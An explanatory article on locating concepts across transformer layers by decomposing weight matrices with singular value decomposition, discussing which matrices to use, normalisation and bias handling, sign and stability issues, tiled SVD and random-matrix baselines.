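# Locating concepts across transformer layers with singular directions

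## What the method does and what "stored in a layer" can mean

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, pass text through a stack of layers, each containing several large matrices of learned weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, often want to know which layers store a particular concept, such as legal vocabulary or the location of the Space Needle. One method that takes little compute is singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear algebra operation that splits a matrix into directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along each. A researcher decomposes a matrix from every layer, labels each direction with the concept it seems to carry, and counts the labels in each layer. The result is a layer profile, a plot that might show many legal directions in layers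 15 to 20 and few elsewhere.

Such a plot shows that the model stores legal vocabulary in layers 15 to 20 only if the singular directions correspond to something the model uses, and if "stores" means something we can establish by counting directions.

### The parts of a layer

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model keeps one running vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers read from it through linear maps and add their results back through other linear maps. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

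GPT-2 medium, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a useful example because much of the early work on the method used it. It has 24 layers, a residual stream of 1,024 numbers per token, 16 attention heads in each layer and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face.

Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens. For the token at position i, a head computes a weight aᵢⱼ for that token and each earlier one, and adds this sum to the stream at i:

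Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at token j. The OV matrix, W_OV, is the product of the head's value and output weights, and it determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. The model computes the weights aᵢⱼ by rescaling the scores xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ so that they are positive and sum to 1. The QK matrix, W_QK, which is a product of query and key weights, therefore determines which tokens the head attends to.

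The feed-forward block, or MLP, handles each token separately:

x ← x + W_out g(W_in x)

MLP-in (W_in) reads the stream and expands it to 4,096 numbers, the neurons. A fixed nonlinear function g acts on each neuron, and MLP-out (W_out) maps the result back to 1,024 numbers. These equations follow *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), except that vectors here are columns and the primer's are rows. The equations leave out a normalising step before each block.

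| Matrix | Copies in GPT-2 medium | Shape (output × input) | Singular directions, at most | Side that faces the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-in | 24 | 4,096 × 1,024 | 1,024 | input |
| MLP-out | 24 | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1,024 | output |
| OV | 384 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 64 | both |
| QK | 384 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 64 | both |
| Unembedding | 1 | 50,257 × 1,024 | 1,024 | input |

The OV and QK matrices are large, but their rank is at most 64, the width of one head. After the last layer, the unembedding turns the stream into a score for each vocabulary token. Because the stream is a sum, each score is also a sum, with one term for each head and each feed-forward block. A direction that a matrix writes to the stream therefore has a direct effect on every token's score. A researcher can multiply the direction by the unembedding to get a list of words, called the vocabulary readout.

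### Singular value decomposition on a small matrix

SVD expresses any matrix W as a sum:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Every v is an input direction, and the u beside it is the output direction that goes with it. All of them have length 1. The v's stand at right angles to one another, and so do the u's. The singular values s are positive and come in decreasing order, and r, the rank, is the number of independent directions that the matrix lets through. For an input x the sum becomes

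Wx = s₁(v₁·x)u₁ + s₂(v₂·x)u₂ + … + sᵣ(vᵣ·x)uᵣ

so each term amounts to "detect v, scale by s, write u".

Take the matrix with rows (14, 2), (16, 13) and (4, 22). It turns two numbers into three, much as MLP-in turns 1,024 into 4,096. Its decomposition has two terms:

- s₁ = 30, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), u₁ = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3)
- s₂ = 15, v₂ = (0.8, −0.6), u₂ = (2/3, 1/3, −2/3)

For the input x = (2, 1), the term with singular value 30 detects 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, scales that to 60 and writes (20, 40, 40). The other term detects 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, scales that to 15 and writes (10, 5, −10). Their sum is (30, 45, 30), the same as multiplying the matrix by x directly.

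Dropping the smaller term leaves the matrix with rows (6, 8), (12, 16) and (12, 16), which is the rank-one matrix closest to the original. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries (900 + 225 = 1,125), so by that measure the larger term makes up 80 per cent of the matrix. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, a tutorial for interpretability researchers, derives both facts. However, the measure doesn't account for which inputs the matrix receives. If real text seldom produces an input along v₁, the larger term will have little effect in practice.

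The same tutorial compares singular directions with neurons, since a neuron in a feed-forward block also has an input direction and an output direction. However, the 4,096 neurons in a GPT-2 medium layer cannot all have perpendicular directions in a 1,024-dimensional space, and a nonlinear function is applied between their inputs and outputs. SVD decomposes one linear map at a time, so it gives separate lists of directions for MLP-in and MLP-out and does not match entries in one list with entries in the other.

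Papers that treat vectors as rows swap u and v. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which decomposes the attention heads of the image-and-text model CLIP, u is the direction a head reads from and v is the direction it writes to.

### The procedure and its origins

The method takes one kind of matrix, such as MLP-out, and computes its SVD in each of the 24 layers. It keeps the leading directions, perhaps the top 40 from each layer, for 960 in all. It then multiplies each output direction by the unembedding and lists the tokens that score highest. If those tokens seem to share a concept, that concept becomes the direction's label. Finally, the method counts the directions in each layer that have the label of interest and plots the counts against depth.

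Beren Millidge and Sid Black described this method for the weights of language models in a November 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for AI safety research. Earlier that year, in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) had translated the weights of GPT-2 medium into vocabulary items without running the model on any text, but they worked directly with the rows and columns of the matrices. Millidge and Black first decomposed each matrix into its singular directions and translated those. Later researchers have used the same decomposition in other ways. In *Beyond Components* (2025), Ahmad, Joshi and Modi split attention heads and feed-forward layers into such rank-one terms and mask individual terms to find out what each contributes.

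Decomposing data is much older than decomposing weights. Karl Pearson (1901) and Harold Hotelling (1933) developed principal component analysis, which is SVD on a table of data after subtracting each column's mean. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace its use on neural networks to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 followed the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Decomposing activations, the vectors that a network computes while it runs, describes what happened on some sample of text, while decomposing weights describes what a layer would do to any input, including inputs that never occur.

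### Features as directions, and superposition

Labelling directions makes sense only if a model represents concepts as directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear when each feature, roughly a property of the input that the network represents, has its own direction and the directions of all active features add up. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect linear representations. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and a matrix can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step, using the same "detect v" operation as in the SVD sum. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models generally work this way. It has a good deal of experimental support but has not been established.

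Even if it holds, the feature directions need not be perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and discarded the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. This is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but this is tolerable when few features are active together. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular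 ones grows exponentially with n. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that, in the same kind of toy network, up to m features can avoid overlap in m dimensions, but any larger number must overlap.

Superposition is awkward for SVD because singular directions are always perpendicular. In the pentagon, SVD can return only two directions, at right angles. No two arms of the pentagon are at right angles, so at most one of these directions can coincide with a feature, and the other must be a mixture of features. The same problem arises on a larger scale in GPT-2 medium if its residual stream carries many more than 1,024 features. But a single matrix may not act on all of them, so its singular directions could match features better than the pentagon suggests. Experiments are needed to determine how often singular directions and features coincide in trained models.

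### Four senses of "stored in layer L"

Suppose a direction does match a concept. People who say that layer L stores the concept may mean any of the following.

- The concept is *decodable* at L. A probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, can tell from the residual stream at L whether the concept is present.
- Layer L *writes* the concept. Its weights add the concept's direction to the stream.
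- The output *depends* on L for the concept. If a researcher disables or corrupts that layer's contribution, the model's answer changes.
- The concept is *editable* at L. A change to the weights there changes what the model outputs about it.

An invented example shows how the four senses can point to different layers. In a 12-layer model, the feed-forward blocks of layers 2 and 3 both add a "Seattle" direction when the prompt contains "Space Needle", and either one would be enough. The direction stays in the residual stream, so a probe can find it at any later layer, but the probe does best at layer 5, after layer 4 has removed some unrelated information. One attention head in layer 7 copies the direction to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Disabling layer 2 doesn't change the answer, because layer 3 still adds the direction, but disabling layer 7 stops the model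 from answering "Seattle". An engineer can make the model answer "Paris" by changing MLP-out in layer 9 so that it writes a "Paris" direction strong enough to outweigh the "Seattle" one. Depending on the sense, the fact is stored in layers 2 and 3, in layer 5, in layer 7 or in layer 9.

A profile from the output directions of MLP-out or OV matrices bears most directly on writing, but it shows only that the layer can write "Seattle" given the right input. A profile from activations bears on decodability. Learning about dependence or editability requires changing the model and looking at the output.

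In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found the same separations in a real model, a 12-layer vision transformer that they fine-tuned to count shapes in synthetic images. The model has one vector for each image patch and a summary vector that it uses for the prediction. They trained probes at each layer to read the count, and they copied activations from one image's run into another's to test whether the predicted count would change to match. By the middle layers, probes read the count from the summary vector with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying that vector changed the prediction only in the final layers. Copying the vectors of patches that contained a shape could change the count in the middle layers, even though probes still did poorly on them there. In the final layers, probes on these patch vectors passed 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the vectors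 had no effect. The experiment covers one small model and 20 pairs of images, so it shows that the mismatch exists but not how common it is.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, a probe along a single vision–language axis was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, while intervening along the same axis had its largest effect at layer 5. The probe narrowed the search to those layers but could not have singled out layer 5. Probes can also score well for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points to one such reason, which is that a probe may memorise individual words. Researchers check for this by training the probe on random labels.

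Even the features used by a single probe differ in how much they affect the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by removing different sets of features from the model's activations. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output in up to 27 per cent of cases. Removing equally large sets that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6 per cent, and removing random sets flipped it in 1 per cent.

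The layers a model depends on for a concept can also differ from the layers where the concept can be edited. The evidence here concerns facts, such as the Space Needle's location. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) corrupted the subject of a prompt with noise, restored the original activation at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the corruption lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. They then changed facts by adding a rank-one matrix to MLP-out in a single middle layer. This matrix has the same form as one term of an SVD, with one direction that detects the subject and another that writes the answer.

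The success of such edits is weak evidence that tracing found where the model stored a fact, because the same edit can work at nearly every layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared edits with tracing results for each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. The edit achieved 99 per cent of the possible improvement at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8 per cent. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, an edit cannot determine which of them the model used. Engineers still use tracing to choose a range of layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B on that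 basis.

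## Choosing a matrix and computing its singular directions

The matrices in a layer have different functions, so a profile can depend heavily on which matrix it is built from. Smaller choices about normalisation, biases and numerical precision also change the directions that SVD returns.

### What the directions of each matrix describe

The input directions of MLP-in describe what the feed-forward block responds to in the residual stream. Each output direction is a vector over the 4,096 neurons, and its length doesn't match the unembedding, so only the input directions can be projected onto the vocabulary.

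The output directions of MLP-out describe what the block can add to the stream, so this matrix is the natural choice for finding the layers that write a concept. Its input directions are patterns over neurons. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026), by Xue and Andrzejak, proposes the rank-one terms of MLP matrices as an alternative to sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to find features.

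In an OV matrix, the input direction of each term describes what the head reads from the token it attends to, and the output direction describes what it writes at the current token. In *Traveling Words*, Molina (2023) compares this to a store of keys and values, in which the model matches a token against the input directions and adds the corresponding output directions. A GPT-2 medium head has only 64 pairs of directions. An input at right angles to all 64 input directions produces no output, and Molina suggests that this lets the model skip an update when there is nothing to add. *From Weights to Concepts* notes that how much an output direction contributes also depends on the attention scores and on how well the input tokens match the paired input direction.

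It might seem simpler to decompose a head's output weights W_O by themselves, but their individual singular directions are partly arbitrary. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M,

(W_O M)(M⁻¹ W_V) = W_O W_V

so training could have produced W_O M in place of W_O, with a matching change to the value weights W_V, and the head would behave identically. The singular directions of W_O would differ between the two versions, while those of the product would not. MLP matrices have no such freedom, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

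In a QK matrix, each term contributes s(u·xᵢ)(v·xⱼ) to an attention score. One direction describes the token that attends, and the other describes the token it attends to. The head writes neither direction to the stream, so a profile of QK directions could show where attention depends on a concept, but not where the model adds one. A head of this size has a maximum rank of 64, which leaves a 960-dimensional space of vectors. Molina's argument implies that, biases aside, a token whose vector lies in this space attends to all others equally. Millidge and Black had much less success with vocabulary readouts of QK matrices than with those of the other matrices, and suggested that QK matrices deal with syntax more than meaning. The *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter* tool in the interpretability library TransformerLens covers only OV, MLP-in and MLP-out matrices.

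Many newer models, including Google's Gemma-2 family, have a gated feed-forward block with three matrices:

x ← x + W_down(g(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication neuron by neuron. W_gate and W_up both read from the stream, and W_down writes to it, like MLP-out. Gemma-2-2B has a stream of 2,304 numbers and 9,216 neurons per layer, so each of the three matrices has at most 2,304 singular directions. Those of W_up are harder to interpret because a neuron's output also depends on its gate. The leading directions may describe neurons whose gate values are nearly always close to zero.

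Any numerical library can then compute the SVD. However, the standard release of GPT-2 stores its matrices transposed relative to the equations here, which swaps the input and output directions. The swap is easy to notice with an MLP matrix because the two vectors have different lengths, 1,024 and 4,096. Both have length 1,024 for an OV matrix, so it is easy to read out the wrong side without noticing. A full SVD of an OV matrix also returns 1,024 pairs of directions, but the last 960 are meaningless because their singular values are zero apart from rounding error.

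### Folding in normalisation and biases

Before each block, GPT-2 normalises the residual stream. Molina describes this step geometrically. The model subtracts the average of a token's 1,024 numbers from each of them, then rescales the result to a length of √1,024 = 32. It multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, γ, and adds a learned offset, β. If n is the rescaled vector, MLP-in receives γ ⊙ n + β, and with its own bias b it computes

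W_in(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (W_in diag(γ))n + (W_in β + b)

Folding the normalisation weights γ into W_in gives W_in diag(γ). This doesn't change the model's output, but W_in and W_in diag(γ) generally have different singular directions unless every entry of γ is equal.

Folding in γ can change the singular directions considerably. The small matrix in the previous section, with rows (14, 2), (16, 13) and (4, 22), has the leading input direction (0.6, 0.8). If γ = (2, 1), the folded matrix has rows (28, 2), (32, 13) and (8, 22), and its leading input direction is about (0.92, 0.40), a turn of about 30 degrees. The folded matrix describes the layer better because it shows how the layer responds to normalised vectors of equal length. *From Weights to Concepts* folds in the normalisation parameters before decomposing CLIP's OV matrices.

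Subtracting the average also matters. Because n always averages to zero, it has no component along the vector whose coordinates are all equal. The raw matrix could have a large singular value along that vector, but it would never affect the model's output. The division that sets the length to 32 differs from token to token, so a fixed matrix can't include it, but it leaves the input's direction unchanged.

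In GPT-2 these corrections apply to the input side of MLP-in and OV, to both sides of QK, and to the unembedding. The output of MLP-out is added to the residual stream without being normalised. Gemma-2 models also normalise each block's output before adding it, so the learned normalisation weights rescale the output directions too.

Biases need a decision of their own, because SVD applies to linear maps and adding a constant is not linear. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, in *Beyond Components*, attach a constant 1 to the input, which turns the bias into one more column of the matrix:

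Wx + b = [b  W][1; x]

They then decompose this larger, "augmented" matrix. Including the bias can change which direction has the largest singular value. For example, the matrix diag(3, 2) stretches the first axis by 3 and the second by 2, so its leading output direction is the first axis. Adding the bias (0, 4) as a column raises the second axis's singular value to √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5, which makes the second axis the leading direction. Most of that value comes from the bias, which the layer adds for every token, whatever the text is about.

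Ahmad, Joshi and Modi worked with GPT-2 small, whose heads also have 64 dimensions. Its augmented QK matrices have rank 64, because the biases are added to the head's 64-number query and key vectors and so add no new dimensions. Its augmented OV matrices have rank 65. They include the bias on the value vector, which also passes through the head's 64 dimensions, and a share of a bias that the whole attention block adds to the stream. That share can point in any direction, so it adds one dimension. *Beyond Components* divides the shared bias equally among the heads. Any other division with the same total would leave the model unchanged but give different singular directions.

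The QK biases bring a different complication, because a singular direction of the augmented QK matrix can partly describe numbers that never affect attention. Multiplying out the biased queries and keys gives four terms. Molina points out that two of them add the same amount to the score of every token that a given token might attend to, so they cancel when the model converts scores into weights that sum to 1. The remaining bias term raises or lowers a token's score regardless of which token is attending to it.

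A layer profile aims to find what a layer writes in response to particular content, so it makes sense to fold in the normalisation weights and leave the biases out of the SVD. Reconstructing the layer's full output requires the biases. The choice has to be the same in every layer, and anyone repeating the work has to know what it was. According to the TransformerLens documentation, the library's default settings do not replicate the 2022 post very well. By default, the library folds and centres weights as it loads a model, which may account for some of the difference.

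### Reading both signs

SVD does not fix the sign of a direction. Since

s(−u)(−v)ᵀ = suvᵀ

a program can return u and v or −u and −v, and both are correct. Two programs may disagree, and so may the same program on two machines. Flipping only one of the pair is an error, because it changes the matrix.

The term s(v·x)u adds a positive multiple of u to the stream when v·x is positive and a positive multiple of −u when it is negative, so reading only the tokens that score highest on u would miss half of what the term can write. The highest-scoring tokens for −u are the lowest-scoring tokens for u, so a researcher can find them at the bottom of the list from the same multiplication.

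Millidge and Black found that the two ends of a singular direction often represented different aspects of one broad subject, and sometimes opposites. They describe a direction from one head in GPT-2 medium with fire at one end and ice at the other. The leading direction was usually an exception, with the most frequent tokens in the vocabulary at one end and the least frequent at the other.

Taking 40 directions from each of 24 layers gives 1,920 lists of tokens to read, one for each end of each direction. A profile that counts labels from only one end depends on the sign the software arbitrarily chose. The weights alone cannot show which end the model uses more, so finding out requires running text through the model and recording how often v·x is positive. In a QK matrix, a term raises the attention score when u·xᵢ and v·xⱼ have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ, so the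 positive end of u pairs with the positive end of v, and the negative end with the negative.

### When singular values are nearly equal

Singular directions can be unstable even when the matrix barely changes. The matrix diag(1.00, 0.98) has the two axes as its singular directions. Suppose a small error adds 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries. For a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries a and d and off-diagonal entry e, the directions turn by an angle θ, where

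tan 2θ = 2e/(a − d)

Here that ratio is 0.02/0.02 = 1, so the directions turn by 22.5 degrees. The same error in diag(1.00, 0.50) turns them by only 1.1 degrees, because the rotation depends on the size of the error relative to the gap between the singular values. In the first case the singular values hardly change (they become 1.004 and 0.976), so a plot of them doesn't show that the directions have turned.

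If one axis stood for legal words and the other for musical ones, the leading direction would now be 0.92 of the legal direction plus or minus 0.38 of the musical one. Its readout might mix the two vocabularies, and a researcher could reasonably conclude it has no clear meaning. When two singular values are exactly equal, rotating both u's and both v's by the same angle leaves the matrix unchanged, so the individual directions are arbitrary and only the plane each pair spans is well defined.

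A reader raised this problem in a comment on the 2022 post, pointing to a plot in which nearly all the singular values of an OV matrix appeared to be either about 10 or about 0. If so, the matrix did little more than pick out a subspace, and the singular directions inside it were probably mixed together. One of the post's authors agreed that close singular values would make the directions unstable but said that the plot was misleading. The matrix has rank 64, and the plot also included the near-zero values after the 64th, which compressed the scale and hid the differences among the first 64. A corrected plot showed those 64 values falling roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and the author judged that no adjacent values were close enough to make the directions unstable.

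The correction answers the strongest version of the objection. If 64 singular values fall evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 0.6, each is about 4 per cent smaller than the one before. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are far too small to mix directions whose singular values are that far apart. But more training also changes a matrix, as does folding in normalisation weights, and nobody in the exchange measured how far the directions move in those cases.

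MLP matrices are more likely to have closely spaced singular values, because they have up to 1,024 of them instead of 64. In a reply, the author described these values as following a power law, which leaves wide gaps between the largest values and narrow gaps between the smaller ones. For example, if the kth value were proportional to 1/√k, the second would be 29 per cent smaller than the first, but the 41st would be only 1.2 per cent smaller than the 40th. A profile that uses 40 directions per layer would then include many whose singular values are close to those of their neighbours.

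According to TransformerLens, numerical instability makes the results of its tool inconsistent across devices. To check whether a direction is stable, one can add a little noise to the matrix, repeat the SVD and compare the directions, ignoring sign. If a direction barely changes, it is stable enough to label, though the label may still be wrong. If several directions change but the space they span does not, it is safer to treat them as a group.

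### Splitting a matrix into tiles

Real text may seldom produce inputs along the leading singular directions. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) therefore looked for directions along which a model writes more in practice. They decomposed blocks of columns separately instead of the whole matrix at once, using Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers.

MLP-out in this model has 9,216 input columns, one per neuron. With the default width of 512, Manvi and Tajreen cut it into 18 tiles, and the SVD of each tile supplied two directions. They then ran the model on a sample of 16,384 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the vector Δh that the matrix wrote for each token. The score for a direction u is

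lift(u) = average of (Δh·u)²/|Δh|² − the same average for a random direction

A lift of 0.1 means about a tenth of the energy, the squared length of the matrix's output, lies along that direction. Scoring each direction against the output of its own tile was also considered, but a tile with a single column would automatically get nearly the maximum score, since all its output lies along that column.

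The table gives the average lift per direction. "Attention output" is the matrix that combines the outputs of all the heads in a layer.

| Layer | MLP-out, tiled | MLP-out, whole matrix | Attention output, tiled | Attention output, whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.192 | 0.080 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.346 | 0.097 |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.202 | 0.090 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.383 | 0.102 |
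| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.146 | 0.055 |

From layer 0 to layer 18, the tiled directions of MLP-out score roughly seven to eleven times as high as the whole-matrix ones. The advantage disappears in the last layer. Individual columns with large weights score 0.018 or less throughout. Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single SVD of the whole matrix is a poor summary of what the model writes on real text.

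The comparison favours tiles because their directions can overlap, which has little to do with how well they describe the layer. Whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, so their shares of the energy cannot add up to more than 1. The average share of 36 such directions is therefore at most 1/36, or 0.028, and scores of 0.012 to 0.016 are about half of that maximum. Directions from different tiles need not be perpendicular. If 36 of them averaged 0.107, their shares would add up to almost 4, which is possible only if many of them overlap and count the same energy repeatedly. Several tiles may have produced the same strong direction.

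A second experiment tests how much the tiled directions capture together. For each token, it selects eight directions, finds their combination closest to Δh, and measures how much more energy this explains than a random set of the same size. For MLP-out at layer 6, the advantage is 0.539 with one direction per tile and 0.525 with sixteen. For the attention output at layer 0, it rises from 0.508 to 0.635, and nearly all of the increase comes from adding the second direction. Manvi and Tajreen conclude from the flat curves that one or two directions per tile are enough. But each token is limited to eight directions however many are available, which alone could flatten the curves. The experiment also doesn't compare tiles with a whole-matrix SVD, so it can't show whether tiles cover more of what the layer writes.

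Another drawback of tiles is that, for MLP-out, their directions depend on the order of the neurons in the feed-forward block. This order is arbitrary, since shuffling the neurons consistently in all the block's matrices leaves the model unchanged. The shuffle doesn't change the output directions of the whole matrix, but it puts different neurons in each tile and so changes the tile's directions. The attention output is less affected because its columns are grouped by head.

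In the same study, the raw W_up matrix of gated blocks failed the tests, so Manvi and Tajreen multiplied each neuron's row by the average activation of its gate over the text sample. A row of length 5 with an average gate of 0.01 then has length 0.05, while a row of length 1 with an average gate of 0.5 has length 0.5. They also replaced the attention block's raw value matrix with a linear map fitted to predict the attention-weighted mix of values from the block's input.

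These "effective" matrices describe the model's behaviour on a text sample, so the method depends on that sample as well as the weights. Averaging also makes rare concepts harder to find. A gate that opens fully for legal text and stays shut otherwise will have a tiny average in a sample with little legal text. The correction would then shrink the neurons that a search for legal vocabulary is meant to find.

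Manvi and Tajreen report that all 182 combinations of layer and matrix passed their tests. That result deserves little weight, because the tests are easy to pass. One test adds a direction to the stream and compares the change in token scores with the vocabulary readout. The two agree more towards the last layers. A direction can pass if the overlap between the two lists of top 20 tokens is 0.05, which requires only two shared tokens. Layers 0 to 5 are exempt. The minimum advantage in the coverage test is 0.25 for matrices that write to the stream but only 0.08 for the effective matrices. The software also tries several tile sizes and versions of the effective matrices, and keeps the best trial that passes.

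All the results come from one model and a small sample of encyclopaedia text, and Manvi and Tajreen do not claim that the directions have meanings a person could name. The search over tile sizes also complicates a layer profile. If one layer uses tiles of 512 columns and the next uses tiles of 128, a difference in their counts may come from the tiles rather than from the model.

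## Separating learned directions from random ones

SVD returns an ordered list of directions for any matrix, including a random one. Even an untrained layer has a top 40 directions, and a determined reader might find themes in some of their readouts. One safeguard is to compare the labels with those from random matrices. Another, applied before labeling, is to work out which singular values a random matrix could produce and label only the directions whose values fall outside that range.

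### The range for a random matrix

Suppose an m × n matrix, with m no smaller than n, has independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the distribution of its singular values in 1967. When the matrix is large, practically all of them lie between

σ(√m − √n) and σ(√m + √n)

MLP-in in GPT-2 medium is 4,096 × 1,024. For a random matrix of that size with σ = 0.02, the singular values range from 0.02 × (64 − 32) = 0.64 to 0.02 × (64 + 32) = 1.92. The largest is three times the smallest even though the matrix is pure noise, so a downward slope in a plot of singular values isn't evidence of learning. A value outside the range, such as 5 or 0.2, would be. In a square matrix the range starts at zero, so no singular value can be too small to be noise.

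Estimating σ from the standard deviation of all the entries gives too large a value, because learned structure inflates it. For example, raising the 20 largest singular values of the random matrix above to 10 increases the standard deviation of its entries from 0.020 to about 0.029, which moves the range to 0.94–2.82. More than 200 of the unchanged random values are below 0.94 and would look like small learned values. Fitting σ to the median singular value avoids most of this error, because 20 large values barely move the median.

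The formula also fails for some of the matrices that a profile might use. Folding in the normalisation weights gives the columns different spreads, so no single σ describes the folded matrix. The problem is worse for OV matrices, which are products of two factors. If the two factors of a 64-dimensional head are random with σ = 0.02, each has singular values between 0.48 and 0.80, and the nonzero singular values of their product lie between 0.23 and 0.64. The entries of the product have a standard deviation of 0.0032, and the formula for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with that spread gives an upper limit of 0.20, so all 64 values would count as learned. It is fairer to compare an OV matrix with a product of random factors of the same shapes, and a folded matrix with a random matrix that has the same normalisation weights applied. Hayase, Collins and Karakida prove a related result in *Gaussian Equivalence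 for Self-Attention*. Even when the query and key weights are random, the table of attention weights between tokens departs from the Marchenko–Pastur law, because its entries are not independent.

A direction can be learned even if its singular value is inside the range. If we replaced all the u's and v's of a random matrix with meaningful perpendicular directions and kept the singular values, they would still fit the law perfectly. Noise can also mask weak learned structure. Adding one learned term suvᵀ to a large random matrix produces an outlier only if s is greater than σ(mn)^¼, which is about 0.9 in the MLP-in example.

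One way to test whether a singular direction is learned is to check whether its coordinates follow the bell curve expected of a random unit vector, which in 1,024 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/32. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, applied this test to trained networks and could reject randomness only for directions with the largest singular values. However, the test is biased. According to *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022), directions from the random part of a trained spectrum look more random than random vectors should, probably because of the few learned directions beside them. The test can also miss a learned direction whose coordinates happen to follow the bell curve, which might occur if a concept is spread evenly over the residual stream.

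### Which matrices depart from the range

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, applied the law to Google's BERT, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and EleutherAI's Pythia-410M, whose matrices have the same shapes as those of GPT-2 medium. To find independent evidence that the outliers were learned, they collected the activations each matrix receives on ordinary text and computed their covariance matrix, whose eigenvectors are the activations' principal components. They then scored how closely each input direction v of the weights matched its nearest eigenvector, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions would score about 0.12. In MLP-in of BERT's block 10, directions at both ends of the spectrum scored above 0.5, while those inside the random range scored much lower.

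The table gives the pattern in block 10 of the other two models.

| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | outliers at the large end, with overlap | outliers at the large end, with overlap |
| Key and value | outliers at the large end, with overlap | outliers at both ends, with overlap |
| Attention output | no clear outliers or overlap | no clear outliers or overlap |
| MLP-in (in Llama, gate and up) | outliers at both ends, with overlap | outliers at both ends, with overlap |
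| MLP-out | outliers at both ends, with overlap | no small outliers, little overlap |

Key and value matrices can have small outliers in Llama but not in Pythia because Llama's are not square. Llama's value matrices have few large outliers, though, when averaged over all blocks. Staats and colleagues calculated the random range from each matrix's own entries, so an inflated standard deviation σ may account for some of the small outliers. An inflated σ wouldn't make random directions line up with the data, so the overlap with the data is better evidence than the outliers that directions with small singular values were learned.

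The differences between matrix types mostly persist across depth. In Pythia, block 5 looks like block 10, but in block 15 the attention output matrix gains some overlap at large singular values and MLP-out loses its overlap at small ones. The amount of departure from randomness varies more with depth. Pythia's value matrix has many more large singular values in block 20 than in block 2, which Staats and colleagues attribute to stronger training signals near the output. A profile that counts every outlier could therefore rise with depth for almost any concept.

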